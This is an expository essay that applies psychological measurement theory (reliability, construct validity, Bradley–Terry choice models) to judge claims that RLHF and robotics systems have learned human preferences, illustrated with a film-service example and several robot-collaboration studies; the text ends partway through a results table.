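# Judging claims that AI systems have learned human preferences

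## How a measurement can be valid, and how systems are taught preferences

Preference learning is machine learning that uses people's choices, ratings, corrections or demonstrations to infer what they want. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained language models towards what they call "a unified representation of human preferences". Their training data recorded which of two answers on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes).

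Votes on StackExchange are related to preferences, since people tend to upvote answers they find correct or useful. A model that predicts votes has therefore learned something about the voters. But these voters are a small fraction of humanity, and an upvote may mean that the voter thinks an answer is correct rather than that they like it. Whether predicting votes justifies the claim that a model has learned human preferences is a question about measurement, and psychologists have studied such questions since at least the 1950s.

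### From construct to claim

Psychologists use "construct" to mean something they want to know about but cannot observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Willingness to take risks is a construct, and so are a person's preferences and values. The words "preference" and "value" each have several meanings.

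Preference learning has the same steps as a study of how willing people are to take risks. In such a study, a researcher gives people an instrument, such as a questionnaire, and each person gives a response, such as a mark on a scale. She fits a function that turns the marks into one score per person. She then reports a metric, perhaps the correlation between the scores and the number of speeding fines, and makes a claim about how willing people are to take risks.

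| Step | Risk-taking questionnaire | The model of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Willingness to take risks | Human preferences |
| Instrument | Questions about taking risks | Pairs of forum answers to one question |
| Response | A mark on a scale | Upvotes and downvotes |
| Fitted function | A rule that turns marks into a score per person | A neural network that gives each answer a score |
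| Reported metric | Correlation with speeding fines | Prediction error on other comparisons |
| Claim | These people like risk | The model represents human preferences |

Other writers divide the chain slightly differently. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a useful extra step near the start, in which the researcher turns a loose everyday idea (the "background concept") into an explicit definition (the "systematised concept") before building any instrument. A researcher studying risk-taking, for example, would decide at this step whether smoking counts.

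The validity theorist Michael Kane treats the later steps as an argument with several links, summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026). The first link runs from what a person did to a score, the second from that score to performance on similar tasks, the third from there to real life, and the last to a decision. Each link needs its own evidence. Good accuracy on fresh comparisons of the same kind supports the early links but not the link to real life.

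### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. In classical test theory, a person's observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E, and reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. It ranges from 0, where scores differ only by chance, to 1, where there is no error.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk-taking from 579,114 respondents in long-running surveys. Some measures were questions about how willing people are to take risks, some were questions about how often they do risky things, such as drinking, and the rest were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon. Reliability averaged 0.61 for self-rated willingness, 0.60 for reported frequency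 and only 0.25 for the behavioural tasks. The statistical model separates error from real change over time, so people growing more cautious does not explain the low figure. One rule of thumb, cited in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, is that scores from two sittings, usually a week or two apart, should have a correlation of 0.8.

The measures closest to direct observation of people's choices were therefore the least repeatable. This may matter for preference learning, which relies heavily on choices, though picking the better of two chatbot answers differs from picking a lottery.

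Researchers can buy reliability with repetition. If a test has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test k times as long, made of equivalent items:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Starting from 0.25, doubling the test raises reliability to 0.40. Getting to 0.8 takes a test twelve times as long.

Measurement error has several sources, and repetition averages out only the error that varies from one repetition to the next. Generalisability theory, an extension of the classical model, estimates separately how much scores vary with the person, the item, the rater and their combinations. Peh and colleagues report that in tests of practical performance, scores vary widely with the combination of person and task, so a person's score depends a good deal on which tasks they get. In preference data, the same breakdown would show how much answers change when the same rater sees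 the same pair again, when another rater sees it, and when the pair changes. Changes in the same rater's answers may already be a problem, since Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often answer without having a settled preference.

### Evidence that a measurement is valid

A person who wants to seem bold may give the same bold answers to a questionnaire every year. The questionnaire is then reliable, but it measures the wish to seem bold rather than boldness. Construct validity, the degree to which a measurement supports claims about the construct it is said to measure, therefore needs evidence beyond reliability.

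Cronbach and Meehl wrote after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Where an accepted measure of a construct exists, test makers can simply compare their test with it, but many constructs have no such measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test needs no further defence as a way of predicting sweat. But if someone says that it measures proneness to anxiety, the tester needs more evidence to rule out other interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Likewise, a reward model (a neural network trained on people's comparisons to score a language model's answers) may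 predict people's votes very well and still be poor evidence about their values.

Evidence about content concerns whether the items cover the construct. A risk questionnaire that asks only about money leaves out other areas, such as driving and health. Bagaïni and colleagues sorted their measures into 14 areas of life and found that the behavioural tasks covered four, all financial, while the self-ratings covered nine. Comparisons drawn from one forum have the same weakness when used to measure what people want in general.

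Convergent evidence comes from agreement between different ways of measuring one construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe a continuum from reliability, shown by agreement between two very similar methods, to validity, shown by agreement between two very different ones. Measures of risk-taking agree poorly. In the review by Bagaïni and colleagues, the average correlation between any two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds, such as a self-rating and a lottery task, it was about 0.1 or lower. A common minimum for measures of the same construct is 0.5. Poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed.

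Agreement between measures can also mislead. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another. Their ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of what the two sets of ratings had in common came from the method. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that several indicators may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement counts only alongside an account of why they should measure the property in question. Two tests of a reward model that both use quick side-by-side ratings could agree because of such a shared bias.

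That is why Campbell and Fiske also ask for discriminant evidence, which is evidence that a measure does not track things it should be distinct from. Lottery tasks, for example, involve arithmetic. If people's choices in them correlated as strongly with a maths test as with other measures of risk-taking, a researcher would have good reason to suspect that the tasks measured skill with numbers.

Predictive evidence shows that scores predict later outcomes outside the test. For risk-taking, these could be hospital visits, investments or arrests, but Bagaïni and colleagues found few studies that had checked whether scores predicted such outcomes. Machine-learning papers report many predictions, but most are of further responses of the same kind, which is nearer to reliability on Campbell and Fiske's continuum.

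Later theorists combined these kinds of evidence into a single concept of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) treats validity as an overall judgement about whether the evidence, including the social consequences of using the scores, supports a particular interpretation and use of them. The two main threats he names are that a measure may leave out part of the construct or pick up something unrelated to it. A questionnaire about risky investments can do both if it is used to measure general willingness to take risks, because it omits health risks and the answers partly reflect wealth. Messick uses "score" for any summary of regularities in what people do. This is broad enough to include a reward function, which represents what someone wants by assigning a number to each situation or action.

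Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) disagree. In *The Concept of Validity*, they hold that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They think researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the response, rather than correlations with other measures. The objection has some force for risk-taking, because the weak correlations leave it unclear whether people have one general willingness to take risks that a questionnaire could measure. It also has force for preferences. It is worth asking of any study whether the rater preferred one answer before being asked, and whether that preference caused the click, but few researchers can trace the whole process. Messick's approach has the practical advantage of allowing degrees of validity and allowing the same data to support one claim but not another.

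### Three ways to learn from people's responses

When a robot learns from its user, engineers usually fix the form of its reward function and leave the details to be learned. In the simplest version, the user watches two movements, such as a robot arm carrying a cup along two paths, and picks the better one. The program adjusts the reward function so that the chosen path gets the higher number, and after enough choices the robot plans paths that score well. The user can also guide the arm through a whole movement (a demonstration) or push it while it moves (a correction). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats all three kinds of feedback as choices from a set. The set contains the two movements for a comparison, every movement the user could have shown for a demonstration, and every push the user could have given for a correction, with each push representing the changed path that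 would result.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer supplies the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that scores well. To apply IRL to recordings of a person driving, an analyst assumes that the driver tends to choose better manoeuvres over worse ones. A program then searches for a reward function that makes the recorded driving likely compared with everything else the driver could have done. This does not require asking the driver anything, but the result depends on the assumption about how people pursue their aims. If the driver brakes late because their mind wandered, the program may attribute the late braking to a taste for risk.

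Engineers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater (a person whose responses engineers use to train or test a system) picks one. The engineers train a reward model on many such comparisons. They typically build it by replacing a language model's last layer so that it outputs a single number, or score, for each answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A simpler option, which Wang and colleagues also used, is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, once the reward model is trained, the engineers use its scores in place of raters' judgments.

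Each set-up needs a choice model, a formula that links what a person prefers to the probability of each response. For comparisons the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

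Only the gap between the scores affects the result. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a score measures only how an answer compares with others, not whether it is good. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. The version in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* multiplies every score by a number β, which represents how consistently people pick the higher-scoring option. A gap of 1 with β at 2 gives 88%, and so does a gap of 2 with β at 1. From these choices alone, nobody can tell whether people have a strong preference and choose carelessly or have a weaker preference and choose carefully.

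Test designers have long used the same S-shaped curve. In item response theory, a standard way of modelling exams, it relates the probability of a correct answer to the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Fitting a reward model is therefore, at least mathematically, a form of psychological measurement.

### How often AI researchers give evidence of validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the builders of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models, supply evidence of validity. A team of 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. The builders defined what 78.2% of them measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the thing measured had many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition.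 The builders gave some evidence of validity for 53.4% of the benchmarks and used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results for 16.0%.

The percentages are somewhat imprecise. When two reviewers read the same paper, which happened for 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also mostly covers tests of what models can do, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. *The Benchmark Trap* goes further and calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack validity evidence. These counts do not support such a strong conclusion, because a claim can be true even if a paper gives no argument for it.

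Alignment benchmarks are the benchmarks most similar to preference studies, and Bean and colleagues single them out for contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". More data will not settle a dispute over definitions. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't.

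## Deciding what the claim says

The two psychologists in Cronbach and Meehl's example could end most of their dispute by each saying what they mean by "aggressiveness". Researchers who say that a system has learned human preferences may also mean different things. At least four meanings are common, and each goes further beyond the data than the one before.

### Four claims about one film service

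Suppose a streaming service shows its subscribers two film posters side by side and records which film they play. The engineers train a model on a million of these choices, and it correctly predicts 75% of the choices in a new batch. One subscriber, Ana, usually picks thrillers over documentaries. What can the engineers say they have learned?

They can make a response claim, which is that the model predicts how these people answer this kind of question. A reader may infer that the model will do about as well on the next batch of posters. Accuracy near 50% on that batch would refute the claim. The claim does not cover why people chose as they did. If most subscribers play whichever film is on the left, a model that has learned this habit supports the claim as well as one that has learned their tastes.

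A ranking claim is the claim that the model has recovered the ordering behind the responses. Ana's ordering should then be the same however the service asks about her preferences, so a reader may expect the scores to predict her favourite out of ten films, or how much she would pay to rent each one. If she picks the thriller over the documentary but would pay more for the documentary, the claim fails, because either the model has missed her ordering or she has no single ordering to recover.

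Next, the service starts automatically playing the film with the highest score. The guidance claim is that a system acting on what it learned does what these people prefer. If this is true, Ana can reasonably let the service choose for her. The claim is false if subscribers who try both arrangements would rather have the films they pick for themselves. A model with a good record on pairs can still fail here, because the highest-scoring film in the whole catalogue may be unlike any in the data.

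The value claim is that the system has captured what people care about and would endorse on reflection, across situations. If this is true, the service should still suit Ana after she has a child or starts a job with early mornings, and she should approve of its aims once someone explains them to her. If she looked back over a year of recommendations and said that she had wanted to watch less, and to watch with her family, that would be strong evidence against the value claim, even if the model had predicted every one of her choices.

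The four claims are ordered from narrowest to broadest, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. A service could play Ana a film she loves every night while misordering thousands of films she never sees, which would make the guidance claim true and the ranking claim false. Evidence for an earlier claim does not automatically support the later ones either, and the 75% figure supports only the response claim.

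### What people mean by a preference

Part of the disagreement over these claims comes from an older one about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what people buy, without guessing about their minds. He mainly required that choices be consistent, so that someone who chooses A when B is affordable does not choose B on another occasion when A is affordable. Many economists still use "preference" to mean a pattern of choice. If the choices are consistent enough, an economist can give each option a number, called its utility, and describe the person as if she were maximising it.

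On this account, "Ana prefers thrillers" means that she picks them. The response claim is already a claim about preferences, and the ranking claim adds only that her choices are consistent. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out some advantages: an AI system can observe the data it needs, and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. The drawback is that a preference can no longer explain a choice. On a strict reading, Ana cannot pick a film she does not prefer.

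The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that choice and preference are different things. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture on RLHF, lists this objection among the early challenges to utility theory. In 2012, the philosopher Daniel Hausman offered a fuller alternative, in which a preference is a person's overall comparison of options, based on everything she considers relevant. Her preferences and beliefs together cause her choices. Choices are then evidence about preferences, much as questionnaire answers are evidence about willingness to take risks. Someone who makes a ranking claim usually needs an account like this, because the claim is about something that underlies the responses.

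Values are different again. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". If Ana picks a film for its short length only because she wants to sleep, shortness is not one of her values. Honesty is one if she picks a film because it treats its subjects honestly and she cares about honesty for its own sake. She must also be someone who would endorse the criterion on reflection, which rules out habits she would rather not have.

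Reflection may not give a single answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences exist at several levels and over several time spans, that people partly form them while using a system, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. Ana may want a thriller tonight and want to learn some history this year. Anyone who makes a value claim about her has to say which of these counts, and why.

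The mathematics does not show which account of preference a researcher has in mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that a preference in the formal sense is just an ordering of two options. The ordering can represent which option a person tends to choose, which they like more, or which they judge to be better all things considered. Ana might tend to choose thrillers, but enjoy comedies more and think documentaries are the best use of her evening.

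### Why a choice does not reveal a ranking

If beliefs and preferences cause choices together, nobody can infer a person's preference ranking from a choice without knowing what the person believed. Suppose two new films, *Lantern* and *Harbour*, are each either a comedy or a horror film. Ana wants a comedy, and from the posters she thinks there is an 80% chance that *Lantern* is one and a 30% chance that *Harbour* is. Ben, another subscriber, wants horror, and from the same posters he thinks there is an 80% chance that *Lantern* is horror and a 30% chance that *Harbour* is.

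Say that the right kind of film is worth 1 to each of them and the wrong kind 0. *Lantern* then has an expected worth of 0.8 to both and *Harbour* 0.3, so both lean towards *Lantern*, although they rank comedy and horror in opposite orders. If p is the probability a person gives to a film's being a comedy, and u is what each kind of film is worth to them, the advantage of *Lantern* is:

(p(*Lantern*) − p(*Harbour*)) × (u(comedy) − u(horror))

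For Ana this is 0.5 × 1, and for Ben it is −0.5 × −1. The choices depend only on the product, which is 0.5 in both cases.

More choices of the same sort would not distinguish Ana from Ben. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with the choice-consistency parameter β set to 2, each picks *Lantern* 73% of the time. They would keep picking films like it at that rate over a thousand similar pairs, as long as their beliefs stayed the same.

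Suppose that *Lantern* is in fact the horror film and *Harbour* the comedy. A model that uses the films' true genres and ignores subscribers' beliefs will treat both Ana and Ben as horror fans. The response claim is still true, because Ana will keep picking films with posters like *Lantern*'s as long as they mislead her. But the ranking claim is false for her, and a service that acted on it would play her horror films. To tell the two subscribers apart, the engineers have to learn or change what Ana and Ben believe about the films. If the engineers print the genre under each poster, the probability of picking *Lantern* falls to 12% for Ana and rises to 88% for Ben.

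A rater who compares two chatbot answers can be in Ana's position. The rater may want the accurate answer but choose the false one because it sounds well informed. The choice then shows which answer the rater believed was accurate, and a reward model trained on many such choices may learn to favour answers that sound well informed.

### What a system should follow

Even if the engineers did recover Ana's ranking, they would still have to decide whether the service should follow it. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could follow, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) complains that the AI literature often confuses them. The definitions below are Gabriel's, slightly shortened, with film examples added.

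| Target | The system does what ... | The film service |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I instruct it to do | Plays the exact title Ana typed, even if she meant the remake |
| Expressed intentions | I intend it to do | Plays the remake |
| Revealed preferences | my behaviour reveals I prefer | Plays more films like those she has picked |
| Informed preferences | I would want if I were rational and informed | Plays what she would pick if she knew the genres |
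| Interest or well-being | is best for me, objectively speaking | Suggests that she go to bed |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society | Also considers the children in the room |

A guidance claim is ambiguous until its author picks a row. "The service does what Ana prefers" could refer to her revealed preferences or her informed ones, which conflict in the case of *Lantern*.

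Gabriel gives several reasons not to rely on revealed preferences alone. People choose things that harm them, sometimes out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how others live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt to deprivation, so someone who has had little may ask for little. And observed choices provide little information about situations that people rarely meet, such as emergencies, where mistakes may matter most. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) refers to an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough, partly because a click on a link need not reflect a person's values.

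Moving down the table to informed preferences means correcting the choices people are observed to make, and observation alone can't determine which choices count as mistakes. Gabriel also notes that a rational and informed person can still want to harm others. He favours values as the target, though he accepts that in practice a system would follow people's beliefs about value. So even when a claim about values is well supported, the system could have captured exactly what a cruel person cares about and endorses.

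Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences can stand in for values at all. They criticise a group of views they call preferentist. The main ones are that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

They first object that a preference is a "thin" concept, since an ordering leaves out the reasons for it. If Ana liked a thriller for its wit, she may enjoy a witty documentary, but she probably won't if she liked the thriller for its car chases. Without her reasons, a model has little basis for predicting whether she will like a new kind of film.

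They also argue that people cannot always weigh their values against one another. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, without thinking them equal. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent the difference, because two options that people pick equally often get equal scores. Yet a small moving allowance should persuade someone who finds the options exactly equal to move, while it may do nothing for someone who cannot compare them.

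When engineers ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions, the raters judge how good it is as an answer of that kind, not whether it is good overall or good for the user's life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore expect reward models to guide a system reasonably well within the setting where raters gave their judgments, but to generalise poorly beyond it.

This critique is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. They describe their paper as a broad review that does not aim to give a decisive argument for any one thesis. Their critique mainly weakens value claims that rest on comparisons from one setting. It has little effect on narrow ranking and guidance claims, and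 none on response claims.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defends reward functions by arguing that they can encode any desired behaviour, provided that the reward may depend on earlier events as well as the current situation. That seems right about what a reward function could represent, but it is not evidence that a reward function fitted to a particular set of clicks represents what people value.

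### How the wording slides

A paper can shift from one claim to another by using the same word in two senses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives "value" as an example. In reinforcement learning, a value is a numerical estimate of future reward. A chess program might assign a board position a value of 0.7 because it expects to win from there 70% of the time. In discussions of alignment, a value is a moral or ethical principle. Lambert writes that papers on RLHF use both senses and do not always distinguish them. A language model's "value function" usually estimates the score the reward model will give an unfinished answer, and an engineer can improve that estimate without learning anything more about what people care about.

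Researchers also use "reward" loosely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list some who use it to mean how desirable a situation is in itself, a biological signal that helps animals learn, how useful a step is towards something else, or a goal.

The terms come from fields with different aims. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea of scoring choices back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh the probability of a good or an evil as well as its size. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet a few conditions, such as ranking any two options, a theorist can describe that person as maximising expected utility. "Reward" came from experiments on animal learning. Much of the mathematics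 came from control engineering, where a goal such as using the least energy has a clear optimum. RLHF applies these tools to people's opinions of text, which have no such optimum.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick distinguish assumptions, which theorists in these fields state openly, from presumptions, which engineers rely on in practice. One assumption is that researchers can quantify and measure all preferences. One presumption is that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values. Anyone who holds that presumption can go from a response claim to a value claim without noticing that the two differ. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick use the term "reward model" because it describes how engineers use the network without suggesting that the network represents human values accurately.

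In his lecture, Lambert says that essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold in RLHF. Some of his reasons are good. For example, preferences shift during labelling and depend on how someone frames the question. But he also mentions that preferences have many dimensions, which does not by itself break the conditions. Ana can care about wit, length and honesty and still rank every film consistently.

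*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 papers, is the best evidence on how researchers define their terms. In different papers, "preferences" meant usefulness for some purpose, taste in style, or principles of behaviour. "Values" meant what is useful or good in itself, socially acceptable behaviour, or decisions unlikely to do harm. Some papers stated even vaguer aims, such as having a "positive impact on society".

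The vocabulary also changed over time. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 that trained older kinds of language systems on feedback. None aimed at human values, and they instead discussed preferences in tasks such as translation and dialogue. Among the 50 papers on large language models, one group sought "value alignment", and in others the line between preferences and values was hard to draw. The review's search ended in February 2023, so it cannot show whether definitions have improved since.

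The problem predates RLHF. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

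His advice also works on claims about preferences. The "unified representation of human preferences" that Wang and colleagues aimed for becomes a unified representation of G0034, so a reader has to ask what G0034 is. Judging by the training data, it is whatever in a forum answer predicts net votes. Any link between that and what people prefer needs an argument.

### When a technical definition is enough

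Researchers can fairly reply that every science gives ordinary words technical meanings. In physics, a person who holds a heavy box still for an hour does no work on it, but physicists don't conclude that the person made no effort. "Preference" is a convenient word for data in which people pick one thing over another, and a paper full of arbitrary names like G0034 would be hard to read. Many authors also define their terms, as most of the benchmark builders in Bean and colleagues' review did. Even McDermott ended his paper by saying that people in other fields would have equally bad faults.

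Mitchell answers this defence by arguing that shorthand can mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. Her examples include an IBM executive's statement that the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Quotations like this show that loose wording reaches the public, but they are weaker evidence that it shapes experts' thinking, because the speakers may have known what the program did.

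A reader can fairly easily check whether the defence holds for a given paper by replacing the word "preference" with the paper's own definition wherever it appears, above all in the title, abstract and conclusion. Suppose a paper defines a preference as the answer that a rater picked. "Our model predicts preferences with 75% accuracy" becomes "our model predicts which answer raters picked with 75% accuracy", which the data can support. "Our assistant respects users' preferences" becomes "our assistant respects the answers that raters picked". The original claim was about users, not raters, and predicting raters' picks is not evidence for it. The paper has moved from a response claim to a guidance claim.

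The same check applies to the reasons given for a paper's importance. If a paper is presented as important because powerful AI systems must share human values, but its experiment measures agreement with raters, then its importance depends on the claim's ordinary meaning, while its evidence concerns the technical one. Physicists avoid this problem with "work" because they don't use their technical definition to draw conclusions about work in the ordinary sense.

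A definition is not enough if it combines two claims. Kirk and colleagues quote a 2020 paper that defines a value-aligned system by two conditions: it decides as people would in comparable circumstances, and its decisions will probably, at least in theory, do no harm. A response claim covers only the first condition, because people often make harmful decisions. A system that predicted those decisions perfectly would meet the first condition and fail the second.

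## What robotics studies measure

Tasks in robotics studies are often small enough to describe in full, which makes it easy to replace the word "preference" with what the researchers measured. For example, a person drills three screws, or decides forty times whether to wait for an armoured vehicle. The studies differ mainly in what the researchers fitted to people's responses. Some sorted people into types, and some fitted a single number. Others tried to recover weights that the experimenters had given participants, or a reward function that explains choices between two movements.

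### Sorting people into types

A robot that had to learn each worker's habits from scratch would need a lot of data from everyone it worked with. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, proposed that the robot learn a few types of worker in advance, so that it only has to work out which type a new person belongs to. In their main task, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills each one. To find out how people wanted the robot to behave, the researchers had 18 people swap roles with it, so that the robot placed the screws and the person drilled. Each person gave three demonstrations.

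The program describes each type with a table that gives the probability of each action given the previous one. It starts with random tables and assigns each demonstration to the table that makes it most probable. It then recalculates each table from the demonstrations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Suppose one table gives a 90% chance of drilling straight after a screw goes in, and another gives 10%. Each time a person drills straight after a screw goes in, the odds in favour of the first table rise ninefold, so doing it twice raises them 81-fold.

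The program found two types of people. The "safe" type waited until all the screws were in place before drilling, and the "efficient" type drilled each screw as soon as it was in. For each type, the program then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function whose best behaviour resembles the demonstrations, although other reward functions could also fit the demonstrations.

To test the sorting, the researchers left out one person at a time, formed the types from the other 17, and had the program assign that person to a type. An expert who did not know the algorithm also labelled the participants by hand. The program and the expert agreed 96.5% of the time on average, which is less than one disagreement among 18 people.

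The results show that the program sorts demonstrations much as an expert does. But the expert labelled the same actions, so the agreement is not evidence of why people acted as they did. The expert also chose the names "safe" and "efficient". Someone who waited to drill may have been worried about the drill or may have found that order easier to remember, so a neutral label such as "type 1" would describe them equally well.

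The result also does not show that people come in two types. The researchers tested every number of types from two to ten, so they could not have found that one was enough. They chose among these numbers using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rises with better fit and falls with every extra probability in the tables. If the task has seven distinct actions (three placements, three drillings and waiting), each further type adds 42 probabilities. With 51 demonstrations from 17 people, a third type then improves the score only if it makes the average demonstration about five times as probable. Smaller differences between people would go unnoticed. For instance, the order in which the screws went in had no effect on the types.

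Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested what happens when people depart from their demonstrations. Their participants rarely did, so the researchers simulated a person who placed a random screw with increasing probability. The robot's average reward held steady, while an earlier method that learned from one person's demonstrations did worse and worse. That is useful, but the simulated people varied only which screw they placed, so the test cannot show how the robot would cope with someone who changed their mind about when to drill.

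The data support the response claim that the program can tell from a few demonstrations which of two drilling orders a person will follow. There is also a little evidence for a stronger claim, because participants confirmed in a questionnaire afterwards that they had wanted the same thing from the robot when they worked with it as when they demonstrated. Supporting a guidance claim would also require people to compare this robot with one that ignored their type, and Nikolaidis and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

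In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021), Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues had 18 people assemble an IKEA bookcase with 32 connections and tried to predict which part each person would need next. Accuracy was 69% when the program grouped people by their individual actions, 80% by larger steps such as "connect all the shelves", and 82% by both. Grouping by larger steps produced three groups, and several people fit none of them.

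Nemlekar and colleagues then built an online version of the task. The 52 people who completed it took 17% less time with the program's help than without it, and they rated the help highly for matching their preferences. This is some evidence for a guidance claim about fetching shelves. It would be stronger if the study had compared the program with a helper that ignored preferences, since such a helper might also save time. Participants in the bookcase task also had to work as fast as they could, so the order they chose may show which order they believed was fastest rather than which they preferred.

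### Fitting one number

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2024) represent "the human's values" with a single number. Participants play a video game in which a soldier searches 40 sites for gunmen. Before each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat, and a program advises the player whether to send in an armoured robot first, but the player makes the final decision. Waiting for the robot takes about 15 seconds, and a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health.

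The model assumes that each player wants to keep this cost low:

w × (health lost) + (1 − w) × (time lost)

The number w is the weight on health, and the program estimates it from the player's decisions. In a simulation in Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, an injury and a delay each count as a loss of 10. If the chance of a threat is p, going in unprotected has an expected loss of 10wp, and waiting has a loss of 10(1 − w). The player should therefore wait whenever p is above (1 − w)/w, which is 43% when w is 0.7 and 67% when w is 0.6. A player whose w is 0.5 or less should never wait. Decisions can therefore distinguish players whose w is above 0.5, but the best decisions are the same at 0.1 as at 0.5, so only the pattern of mistakes could distinguish those two players.

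Players may also follow advice because they trust it. The model assumes that a player with trust t accepts the advice with probability t, and otherwise decides according to w, with some randomness. This makes acceptance weak evidence about w. Suppose trust is 0.7, and a player deciding alone would choose the advised action 90% of the time under one value of w and 30% under another. The chance of acceptance is then 97% or 79%, so an acceptance does little to distinguish the two values. The chance of refusal is 3% or 21%, so a single refusal favours the second value by seven to one. In the first experiment, players accepted about 36 of 40 recommendations, which left roughly four refusals per mission to learn from.

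The estimate also depends on players' beliefs. If a player thinks the drone exaggerates, she will skip the armoured robot more often, and the program will lower its estimate of how much she cares about the soldier's health.

Each participant played with three versions of the adviser. One had fixed weights and treated the player as sharing them. Another estimated the player's weight but used it only to predict what the player would do. The third, adaptive version based its advice on the estimated weight. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the program started with a probability distribution for w based on earlier players. In the second, with 24 students, it started with every value of w equally likely.

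| Average result | Fixed weights | Estimates w but does not adopt it | Adopts the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed start: trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed start: advice accepted, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed start: willingness to rely (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
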